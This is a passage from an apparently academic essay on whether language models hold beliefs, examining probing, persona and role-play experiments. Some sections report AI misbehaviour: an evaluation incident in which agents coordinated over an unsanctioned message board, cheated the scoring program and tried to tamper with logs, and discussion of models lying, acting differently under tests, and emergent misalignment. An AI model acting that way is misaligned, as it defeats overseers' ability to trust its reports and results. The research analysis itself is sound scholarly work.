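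For each case, Smolin and Wilder put 16 questions to the model separately. Three concerned probability: one asked for a number, one for a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one for a range. Another asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 specified what was at stake, in one of three ways:

- Screen the patient if the chance of disease is at least 20 percent.
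- Accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient costs four times as much as screening a healthy one.

These three are the same problem for anyone who only wants the best average result. If z is the probability of disease, the bet is worth 4z − (1 − z) points on average, which is positive when z is above 0.2. Other versions used thresholds of 5, 10 and 33.3 percent, with bets and penalties adjusted to match.

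The statistical model gives each case one hidden number z between 0 and 1. For each yes-or-no decision j, it says that

logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z))

βⱼ sets how sharply the decision depends on z. It has to be positive, so a higher z can never make "yes" less likely. The threshold is the value of z at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, where logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ. If βⱼ is 3 and αⱼ is 4.16, the threshold is 0.2, and the probability of "yes" is 0.83 when z is 0.3 and 0.08 when z is 0.1. If βⱼ is only 0.5 and the threshold is the same, those probabilities are 0.57 and 0.40, so the decision hardly depends on the belief. The probabilities the model reports vary around an average of z, which puts the hidden z on an ordinary probability scale.

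Without such restrictions the test would be worthless, because a single number can encode anything. Its decimal digits could simply list all sixteen answers.

Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on most of the cases and tested it on the rest. For each test case, they inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. They scored the predictions with the concordance index, which measures how often the predictions correctly order two cases that the model answered differently. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1.

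The most capable of the nine models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower, and their decisions depended only loosely on z, while the strongest models came close to saying "yes" whenever z was above a threshold and "no" whenever it was below. Allowing two hidden numbers per case, or a more flexible curve, did not improve the predictions. Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is useful to describe highly capable language models as having beliefs, but that it may not be useful for early ones.

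A formula with separate values of α and β for each question might only capture habits tied to particular wordings. For a stricter test, they used one formula for every question that specified the stakes:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τⱼ)]

τⱼ is the threshold that the instructions imply, and α and β are the same throughout. They fitted this formula to two of the three ways of describing the stakes and tested it on the third, did the same with the three domains, and then changed the description and the domain together. For the most capable models, the ordering remained nearly perfect and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variation. Predictions for weaker models became much less accurate. Habits of wording cannot easily explain why a formula fitted to thresholds and error costs in medicine predicts bets about werewolves.

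The experiment is also relevant to Keeling and Street's doubt about whether asking a model for its confidence measures a credence. For the best models, the reported probability alone had more than 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. The reported probability is therefore closely related to what guides these models' decisions, whether or not it measures a credence.

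Smolin and Wilder do not try to settle what would justify the word "belief", and they accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still refuse to use the word. They studied only single decisions about a yes-or-no question. Their prompts told the model to reason in writing before it answered, so z may describe a conclusion the model reached on the spot instead of something it already believed.

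A hospital's risk calculator could pass their test perfectly. It would compute one number from a patient's age and history, display it, and compare it with a threshold the user enters. Few people would say the calculator believes anything about the patient. An interpretationist who wants to distinguish the model from the calculator has to say more about what makes an explanation good enough.

### Accuracy, power and tractability

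Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman proposed an interpretationist account of ChatGPT in 2025. Their account requires that attributing beliefs and desires to a system, and assuming it is rational, predict its actions well enough. They deny that such beliefs are merely "as if" beliefs. Goldstein compares beliefs to tectonic plates, which exist if and only if they are part of the best theory of geology. On this view, beliefs exist if they are part of the best theory of behaviour, whether or not the system contains structured representations. The comparison could also support requiring such representations, since geologists think of plates as physical things that cause earthquakes and would want to find them.

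Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), say a good explanation should make accurate predictions, make them in a wide range of circumstances (power), and let people derive them easily (tractability). Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is tractable but has no power, because nobody can say independently when the apple will want to fall. Saying that a woman buys coffee because she wants some also predicts that she will stop after several cups and may want more tomorrow. Atomic physics would be more accurate, but nobody could use it to predict whether a friend will want coffee.

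They apply the same reasoning to chatbots. If someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may write that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. A full explanation of this output would involve billions of weights and the statistics of the training text, but one can predict most of it with almost no effort by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor. This can work even when the model makes something up. If it falsely says that Lu teaches at Harvard, one can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. But if its further answers about Lu were wildly inconsistent, the explanation would fail for Lu. If its answers were that inconsistent about everything, an interpretationist would deny that it had any beliefs.

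An interpretationist can use these standards to answer the question about the risk calculator. The calculator's number predicts what it does with one kind of patient, but a description of its formula is just as easy to use. The same language model can also play Werewolf and discuss Lu, and no comparably simple formula describes all of that behaviour. Smolin and Wilder's scores measure accuracy, their tests on new domains partly measure power, and using only one number per case keeps the explanation tractable.

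Lederman and Mahowald stress that the standard for attributing beliefs is low. According to many philosophical views, spiders and fish have beliefs, and in Lederman and Mahowald's view a model could have them without being conscious or especially intelligent.

### A new name for Robespierre

Their other argument is based on names that a model invents. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for that person, and state some facts about them. GPT-4 wrote that "Marion Starlight" was born in the eighteenth century, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. If nobody in the training data had used it for him, the name cannot have inherited that reference from human writers, as "Paris" might have. The same problem arises for the names a model gives to parts of a picture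 it has made from keyboard characters.

On the standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to something. Lederman and Mahowald consider four ways in which people could supply the intention instead, and reject three of them:

- The human raters in post-training could supply it, but models without that training produce text that seems equally meaningful.
- The developers could supply it, but two teams might build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's text had meaning.
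- The user could supply it, but a program that generated prompts at random might produce the same request by chance, and the answer would still seem to refer to Robespierre.

They find the fourth, the reader, the most promising, but it seems to give meaning to too much. If a species of frog evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before wet weather, listeners could use the croak to predict rain, but it would not be a word.

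Lederman and Mahowald conclude that either models have intentions, theories of naming need to change, or the new names don't refer to anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, choose the last option. They agree that literal meaning requires certain intentions, but think models cannot plausibly have them. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that names in a model's output get their reference from the developers' intention in designing the model.

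The Robespierre example is also ambiguous because much of the description would fit his ally Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and died on the same day. The model introduced a name for Robespierre if it had settled on him before it began, but if it wrote one plausible detail after another, it may not have intended to name anyone. Asking the model afterwards who Marion Starlight was would not settle this, because it could choose whoever best fitted the finished text. Looking inside the model to check whether features for Robespierre were active when it first wrote the name would give better evidence. The picture example avoids this difficulty because the model can point to the part it has named.

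### Doing without internal evidence

Cappelen and Dever don't think internal evidence is needed. They defend what they call the Whole Hog Thesis, which *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes as the claim that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" on a par with humans. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they start from plain observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. They then argue that answering a question normally requires knowing something, that knowing something requires believing it, and that acting requires intentions.

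Goldstein and Levinstein contrast this direct argument with their own method of checking whether models meet the conditions set by existing theories of belief. The direct argument depends heavily on its first step. In one sense, a railway departure board answers the question of when the next train leaves, but it doesn't know anything. Cappelen and Dever need a stronger sense of "answers" that applies to ChatGPT, and a critic will say that ChatGPT can answer in that sense only if it already has beliefs.

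According to Friedman and Duede, Cappelen and Dever also argue that findings about a model's internals are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting its mental states. They imagine a module that constrains what a brain does but isn't directly involved in its neural circuits. Scientists who only recorded neurons firing would never discover this module, but they would need it to explain the brain's behaviour.

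Unlike this imagined brain, a language model has everything that turns a prompt into token probabilities in its weights and activations. Anything that constrained those probabilities would have to be there too, although it might be spread too widely for current methods to detect. The example therefore shows that researchers shouldn't conclude that a state is absent because their tools haven't found it, but it doesn't show that internal evidence is irrelevant. The claim that such evidence is insufficient is easier to accept, since a probe can recover information that a model never uses.

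### Changing answers and borrowed goals

Behaviour has to be reasonably orderly before beliefs and desires can explain it. Goldstein and Levinstein think a system that only produces text can act, because a person who did everything by text message would still have beliefs and desires. Some models also control machines. Google's PaLM-E, which combines a language model with a robot arm, could find and pick up a bag of potato chips on request. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. An earlier version of ChatGPT made more generous proposals after it had played the responder, which suggests that it took the other side's position into account.

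In these examples, however, the user supplies the goals, and the agent usually starts each session without memory of the last one. Employees also get many of their goals from their employers, so the source of a goal may not matter much by itself. But an employee also wants to be paid and to go home, and those desires still affect what they do when they have no instructions. A model's choices are therefore most informative where nobody has told it what to prefer. Gemma's fairly consistent choices between tasks are some evidence of this kind, although they changed when researchers gave it another character to play.

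Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat. Murray Shanahan and others have pointed out that slightly rewording a prompt can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. One reply is that each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people because it is lying to some of them. The second reply needs independent support, because it could explain away any contradiction.

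In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, weaker models often required a higher z before they said "yes" when a decision was described as a bet, even though the bet was equivalent to the other descriptions. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest model tested. Answers also varied with the reasoning that preceded them. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half the variation in those probabilities came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. People also reach different conclusions depending on which considerations occur to them, so this variation isn't necessarily a failure of rationality.

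Despite the evidence from coding agents, Goldstein and Levinstein consider it an open question whether models have stable enough dispositions to act. They recommend testing whether a model keeps the same strategy in a game when the prompt changes.

### Two explanations of the same bets

Even perfectly stable behaviour can have more than one explanation. The weaker models' reluctance to bet might come from a low degree of belief or from risk aversion. Smolin and Wilder point out that risk aversion could make this reluctance rational.

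Some of these ambiguities remain however many bets we offer. Suppose one agent thinks a patient has a 20 percent chance of being ill and values all points equally. Another thinks the chance is one in three, but values a point only half as much if the patient is ill. Each can bet that the patient is ill, gaining r points if right and losing 1 if wrong. The first agent accepts if 0.2r > 0.8, and the second accepts if ⅓ × ½ × r > ⅔. Both conditions reduce to r > 4. If the bet is instead that the patient is healthy, both accept if r > 0.25. The two agents make the same choice about every possible bet in points, although they disagree about how likely the patient is to be ill.

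Smolin and Wilder choose between explanations of a model's behaviour by assuming that the probability a model reports is, on average, its degree of belief. This is reasonable when the model has no motive to mislead. If a model reported certain risks as higher than it believed them to be, their method would treat the exaggerated probabilities as its beliefs.

Many incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may satisfy every constraint on interpretation equally well, a general problem that *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* traces to the philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson. If several sets do fit equally well, Chalmers's thought log would depend partly on the choices of the person who compiled it. The paper concludes that one must either give up this approach to interpretation or justify stricter constraints.

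Rival interpretations did not worry Davidson much. He compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which use different numbers for the same temperatures. The comparison is less reassuring if an agent is trustworthy on one interpretation and not on another. Internal evidence might then help, though Davidson's interpreter, unlike Lewis's, could not use it. If researchers found one vector that changed with the medical evidence and another that changed with the value of a point, they could examine how the model combined the two.

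### Varying the circumstances

Friedman and Duede also want to begin with behaviour. Probes may detect acceptance instead of belief, so they want researchers to observe the model in varied circumstances as well as probing it. This reason would matter even to a representationalist. They draw on a 2017 critique of neuroscience by John Krakauer and colleagues, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather.

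One of their examples concerns fish that find objects in the dark with a weak electric field. When two of these fish meet, each changes its signal to avoid jamming the other's. Scientists had mapped this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They then observed the fish hunting and found that prey produce much narrower signals, which led them to apply signals of that kind and discover an internal filtering mechanism they had missed.

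Friedman and Duede suggest varying a language model's training and standing instructions, its prompt, the tools available to it, and how much of the earlier conversation it can use. Giving a model tools would let their test of varying the stakes cover what the model does as well as what it writes. For example, a coding agent that had only accepted that its program works should be more likely to run tests before releasing it to customers than before a demonstration.

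Smolin and Wilder's experiment partly tests whether a model believes that a patient is healthy or merely accepts it, because it varies the stakes while the evidence stays the same. The prompts treated missing a sick patient as 2 to 19 times as bad as an unnecessary screening. If a model merely accepted that a patient was healthy, the hidden number behind its decisions might change with the stakes. In the strongest model, the thresholds inferred from its decisions were close to those in the instructions, so any such change was probably small. This counts in favour of belief, though the stakes were only described in a prompt.

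A model may behave differently when it detects a behavioural test, and Friedman and Duede acknowledge that researchers have to allow for this. They think internal evidence can contribute once researchers have formed hypotheses from behaviour, whereas Cappelen and Dever dismiss it.

### Agents that wanted a better score

An incident in July 2026 shows how much beliefs and goals can explain without reference to activations. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) summarises what they found. About 1,200 agents in separate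 sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours, agents developed a cheat that worked throughout the evaluation. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

If the agents wanted a high score and believed that the scoring program would reject an obvious cheat, they would probably study the program, share what they learned and try to alter its evidence. A list of the activations of 1,200 agents would not have made this easier to predict. But the investigators explained the agents' behaviour after it happened, which is easier than predicting it. Their explanation would have stronger support if similar agents lost interest in the logs after learning that the logs did not affect the score.

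### When vectors and answers disagree

An interpretationist can attribute beliefs to a model that contradict what it says, because beliefs and desires can also explain lies. This helps when a model's answers seem to conflict with its internal representations. When Yang and colleagues told a model to lie, it gave false answers, but its early layers still separated true statements from false ones much as they did in an honest run. Suppose the model that played a Volkswagen salesman had told the customer that the rigged emissions test was an accident, but budgeted for deliberate fraud when asked to estimate the company's fines. The best explanation would be that it believed the fraud was deliberate and wanted to make the sale. A representationalist who found a vector for "deliberate" guiding the estimate would agree.

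Researchers who test models for lying rely on this kind of pattern. Smolin and Wilder mention MASK, a test in which researchers identify lies by comparing a model's statements with beliefs they elicit from it separately. Smolin and Wilder's own results support the assumption behind MASK for capable models, at least on the kinds of decision they studied.

The salesman is a liar because the truth still guides some of what he does. The theories disagree more about a system that always acts as if the truth were false. Imagine a robot with a vector that reliably tracks whether a shop is open, and a later layer that always reverses the result. When the shop is open, the robot says it is shut, bets that it is shut, and stays at home even if it wants milk. Davidson's interpreter would say that the robot believes the shop is shut. Representationalists would say that the vector means "open" if they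 think content depends on the information a vector carries, or "shut" if they think it depends on how the robot acts on the vector. On a teleological theory, the answer depends on what training favoured the vector for tracking. But even if the vector means "open", a representationalist like Fodor should hesitate to call it a belief that the shop is open, since such a belief ought to send a robot that wants milk to the shop.

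A vector can also fail to match a model's answers because the model doesn't use it. When UnifiedQA was given misleading examples, its answers became less accurate, but the label-free probe remained accurate. Neither theory supports saying that the model knew the correct answers if changing the vector would affect nothing the model does, because the vector would then have no role in the model and make no difference to its behaviour. Researchers would have to alter UnifiedQA's activations to find out whether it uses the vector.

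In the opposite case, a model acts as if it has a belief, but no probe can find one. An interpretationist can attribute the belief from behaviour alone, while a representationalist must first find an internal representation of it. Othello-GPT was such a case for linear probes until Nanda and colleagues labelled the discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

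## Whether the beliefs would belong to the model, the character or the conversation

A vector could pass every test for a belief and still not be the model's own belief. A historian can keep track of what Ptolemy thought about the sun without agreeing with him, and a model that continues a text about Ptolemy has to do something similar. Anyone who attributes a belief based on a vector therefore has to decide who holds it.

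### Models of authors

Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that models trained to predict text sometimes represent, partially and approximately, the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author and of people mentioned in it. He also argued that these representations affect the model's output, as a person's state of mind affects what they say. In one example, GPT-3 continued a story about Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum. When Pat was a physicist, Pat predicted in the continuation that they would fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration before, Pat predicted that the ball would land first, and the continuation added that this was incorrect.

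Andreas also tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia whose authors' beliefs he knew completely. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe both, even where they contradict each other. The three types are equally common, and each article lists ten propositions that its single author believes. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. A linear probe identified the author's type 98 percent of the time from the activation at the fifth token of a new article. When he started the network from the average activation for type A articles, it produced type A propositions 89 percent of the time.

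If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, 98 percent is about as high as any method could score. A type O author has a 1 in 16 chance of drawing the first five propositions from the same set, which makes the article look like one by a type A or type B author. A third of the authors are type O, so even an ideal guesser would be wrong about one article in 48, for an accuracy of 97.9 percent.

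Andreas denies that the network as a whole has a coherent view of its toy world, because the articles it was trained on contradict one another. He draws the same conclusion about models trained on text by people who disagree. He sees no reason to expect such a model to believe or disbelieve any proposition, because he attributes beliefs only to the agents it represents in a particular context. This seems too strong for subjects on which nearly all writers agree. A model could represent Paris as being in France whoever the author is. Post-training also favours one kind of speaker over the rest.

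### What Noor believes

GPT-3's continuation about the falling leaf contained both Pat's mistake and the correct answer. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) looked for separate representations of what a character believes and what is true in the story. In one of its stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers gave Mistral-7B a story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and recorded the output of each attention head at the last token. They then trained one set of linear probes to predict whether the statement was true in the story and another to predict whether Noor would believe it.

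Many heads carried the first kind of information. Most did no better than chance on the second, but a group in the middle layers was more than 80 percent accurate. To test whether the model uses this information, Zhu and colleagues steered it along a direction for "the character believes this and it is false", then asked it what the character believed.

| Model | Character missed the change | Character saw the change | Both versions right |
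|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33% | 95% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 66% | 85% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 47% | 73% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 74% | 63% | 38% |

Random directions had almost no effect. Mistral improved substantially at telling the two versions of a story apart, but DeepSeek did not, so steering may just have made DeepSeek more inclined to answer that the character was mistaken. The directions also had some effect on related tasks. When Mistral had to infer a character's false belief from the character's actions, a direction taken from the original task raised its accuracy from 22 to 38 percent.

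Zhu and colleagues treat the representation of what is true in the story as the model's own belief. But the pitcher in the story does not exist, so this representation concerns only what the narrator has established, which a model could accept for the length of the story without believing it. A better test would use a story set on a flat earth in which one character suspects that the earth is round. Researchers could then look for separate representations of what the character believes, what is true in the story, and what is true in reality. Only the last would be a good candidate for the model's own belief.

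### Weights, hardware and conversations

In 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed describing chatbots as playing roles. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) traces this idea to a view of the model as a simulator, which might produce a physician, a Shakespearean villain or a conspiracy theorist depending on the prompt. Shanahan adds that a model can play a range of characters at once. The start of a conversation is compatible with many speakers, and each new token narrows the range. On this view there may be nobody to hold the beliefs, since the simulator isn't a character and the characters are numerous and short-lived.

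Chalmers approaches the problem by asking what people are talking to when they talk to a language model. He asks about "quasi-beliefs", which explain behaviour as beliefs do but may not be real beliefs, so that the question doesn't presuppose a mind. As Beckmann and Butlin report his criteria, the thing people talk to should do the following:

- process the user's messages and produce the replies;
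- persist through the conversation;
- have coherent beliefs and desires, or apparent ones;
- have the beliefs and desires it appears to have;
- be a single unified system.

He rejects the model itself, meaning an architecture with a set of weights, because it is an abstract object, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different contexts. He also rejects any particular piece of hardware, because successive replies in one conversation may come from servers in New York, Texas and California, and one processor may handle many conversations at once.

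The beliefs could also belong to the conversation. Lehigh University's announcement of Chalmers's lecture *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* summarises his answer to the title question as "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads". Such an entity can be real without having a fixed location. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* recounts his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which also depends on computers around the world.

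A company may switch models partway through a conversation. Chalmers thinks the user is still talking to the same entity. Beckmann and Butlin disagree, because the second model can't use the keys and values that the first one stored and has to reprocess the transcript from the beginning. Suppose the switch happens just after Claude has written "His hunger", the start of a line it planned to end with "rabbit". The new model has the words but not the plan, so it might end the line with "habit" instead.

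They also use the stored keys and values to answer Jonathan Birch, who thinks that successive steps of a conversation have too little in common to belong to one lasting subject. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 tokens), each carrying a vector of 128 numbers. But when a conversation moves to another server running the same model, that server normally rebuilds these vectors from the transcript, with almost identical results. The links therefore contain very little that the transcript and the weights don't already determine, and Birch could use this to support his view.

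### Characters that recur

A conversation isn't always coherent either, because a user can push a model into behaving like someone else halfway through. Beckmann and Butlin therefore consider personas, which they define as stable characters that have broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits and that researchers can identify again in other conversations. A persona vector is a direction in the activations that changes such a trait.

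Much of the evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's character broadly. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. It then gave misaligned answers to some questions unrelated to code, including answers hostile to humanity, while models trained on secure code gave none. Other groups found directions for an "evil" or "toxic" character in models trained this way. Adding such a direction to the activations produced the behaviour, and subtracting it suppressed it. Another model, trained to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files, named Hitler as a dinner guest. Beckmann and Butlin argue that coding examples can't have taught a model whom to invite to dinner, so the training must have activated a character the model could already produce.

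Christina Lu and colleagues recorded the average activations of three models as they played 275 roles. In Gemma 2 27B, 4 directions accounted for 70 percent of the variation between roles, compared with 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The most important direction ran from roles like teacher and librarian, which resemble the usual assistant, to roles like ghost and nomad. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that this space contains a few regions where models tend to settle and from which they are hard to dislodge. They propose regions for the helpful assistant, the evil character and "Aura", Chalmers's name for the apparently conscious being that many users tell him they have met.

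If a persona can have beliefs, each stretch of conversation in which it is active could be a separate mind. Alternatively, the mind could be whatever in the model produces that persona wherever it appears. In that case, a user who lost their account and brought Aura back in a new conversation would have been talking to the same mind as before.

In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had taken on the character Aura and edited only the keys and values stored at the model's own earlier tokens, moving them towards those of the assistant character. They asked the model ten times who it was. It always called itself a "ghost in the machine" without the edit and a language model with it. The character evidently persists partly because the model attends to its own earlier activations.

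Memory is also a reason to treat the conversation as the believer. Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker, had a very different personality after an iron rod went through his brain, but he kept his memories, and most people would say he was still Gage. Similarly, when the persona changes within a conversation, the new one has access to everything stored under the old one. Two conversations with the same persona, Aura, share no memories. If one user gave Aura convincing news of an event and another gave it convincing news of the opposite, a single Aura would believe both. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) doubts that the ordinary idea of an AI includes anything like persona regions, though that idea may be wrong.

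Preferences that change with the persona also count against the idea that a single agent is behind all the characters. Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences that their probes would detect under every persona and found no clear evidence of any.

### The flat-earther

Suppose a user asks a model to play a flat-earther. The model writes that the earth is flat, while a truth probe on its activations classifies that statement as false.

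Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) ran very similar experiments in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five general types from the past, and tested it on false claims that the character would have accepted, such as Darwin's belief in an ether that carries light. Prompting alone made the model identify itself as the character every time, but its internal representation of truth changed little. The researchers also trained versions of the model in several ways and measured the change on a scale where 0 is the average reading for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

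| Training | Rise in the reading for false claims | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Training on the character's worldview and self-descriptions | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The comparison with the last row isn't exact, because that row concerns other claims and its probe result comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people who committed them. In the first row, the model often withdrew a claim while still speaking as the character. A direction that separated what the character would accept from what he would reject was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. The model therefore seems to represent Darwin's opinions separately from the facts, much as Mistral represented Noor's.

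Sturgeon and colleagues first put the claims in the user's turn, but their results did not change significantly when they put them in the model's own turn. This matters because Beckmann and Butlin found that in Qwen the main persona direction seems to describe the user during the user's turns, so a probe used there could miss what the character takes to be true.

In this flat-earther example, all the candidates can be said to believe that the earth is round. If the believer is the model, its weights store that information, and the role affects only what it writes. If the believer is the conversation, it believes that the earth is round and is pretending otherwise. The flat-earther is probably too shallow a character to be a believer. Beckmann and Butlin, citing Sturgeon and colleagues, distinguish such roles from personas, so on their account the believer would be the helpful assistant, who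 knows that the earth is round and is playing a flat-earther.

### When the probe follows the role

Suppose that the probe classifies "the earth is flat" as true while the model plays the role. In a similar case, Lampinen and colleagues replayed long conversations and found that the factuality readings reversed.

The answer now depends on which candidate is the believer. The user's request didn't change the weights, so someone who attributes beliefs to the model should say that it still believes the earth is round and that the probe has detected something other than the model's belief. Someone who attributes them to the conversation can say that its belief has changed. If the believer is a recurring character, the flat-earther believes that the earth is flat and the assistant, who is no longer active, believes that it is round.

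Researchers could separate these possibilities by changing the role and the conversation independently. This table gives the reading each candidate would lead us to expect for "the earth is flat", assuming that the probe detects that candidate's beliefs:

| Situation | The model | The conversation | The character |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flat-earther is speaking | False | True | True |
| The user ends the role in the same conversation | False | True, until new evidence changes it | False |
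| An astronomer takes over in the same conversation | False | True, until new evidence changes it | False |
| A new conversation has no role | False | False | False |
| The flat-earther returns in a new conversation | False | Depends on what happens there | True |

If the probe reads "true" in the first row, the first column is ruled out, and anyone who still attributes the belief to the model would need a different probe that stays at "false" throughout. If no such probe exists, it is hard to say where in a running model its belief in a round earth has any effect.

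The conversations that Lampinen and colleagues replayed provide some evidence about the second and third rows. In the debate about consciousness, the readings switched with the speaker, which counts against the view that the beliefs belong to the conversation. When the researchers added an exchange to the chakra conversation in which the model seemed to criticise its earlier claims, the readings moved back towards the facts, though by a smaller amount. Nobody ran the test in the last row, which would show whether a character's beliefs return when the character does.

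The state a probe detects should also affect what the model does. On the usual flat-earth map, a disc with the North Pole at its centre, Santiago and Sydney are about 25,700 kilometres apart, compared with about 11,300 kilometres on a globe. If the model, still in character, had to calculate the fuel for a flight between them, its answer would show which shape it was relying on. A model that allowed fuel for only 11,300 kilometres would hardly count as believing that the earth is flat, whatever the probe indicated.

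Smolin and Wilder suggest the more general method of measuring beliefs separately for each candidate and checking how well they agree. They found that a model's beliefs shift as it reasons, so two conversations can differ even when they begin with the same prompt. Researchers could apply the method to roles by comparing readings on many claims. If the readings agreed closely for the same character across conversations, but poorly between two characters in one conversation, attributing the beliefs to the character would give better predictions. An interpretationist would accept that as a reason to say the character holds them. A representationalist would also want to know whether the character's representations persist between conversations or the model builds them afresh each time.

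### Divided minds

People also believe different things in different settings. David Lewis once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He relied on different parts of this inconsistent set on different occasions. Philosophers call this fragmentation. Someone who attributes beliefs to the model itself could say that it is one believer with many fragments, and that each prompt activates a few of them. Smolin and Wilder make the related point that people also contradict themselves and break the laws of probability in many of the ways that critics hold against models.

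The analogy is weakest across separate conversations. Lewis had one memory, so he could notice that his fragments conflicted and correct his picture of the town for good. Two conversations with the same model aren't connected in this way. If the model works out in one of them that its claims about the earth are inconsistent, the others go on as before, because the weights haven't changed. The analogy is closer within a conversation, since the model can attend to what it wrote earlier and revise it.

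Fragmentation also differs from pretence. An actor who plays a flat-earther every evening doesn't have a fragment that believes the earth is flat, because the claim guides nothing he does outside the performance. A model can play a flat-earther as soon as it is asked, and then play someone who thinks the earth is hollow. A better example of fragmentation is the model that Slocum and colleagues trained on a false law of gravity. It relied on the law in one task and rejected it in another, although nobody had asked it to play a role in either.
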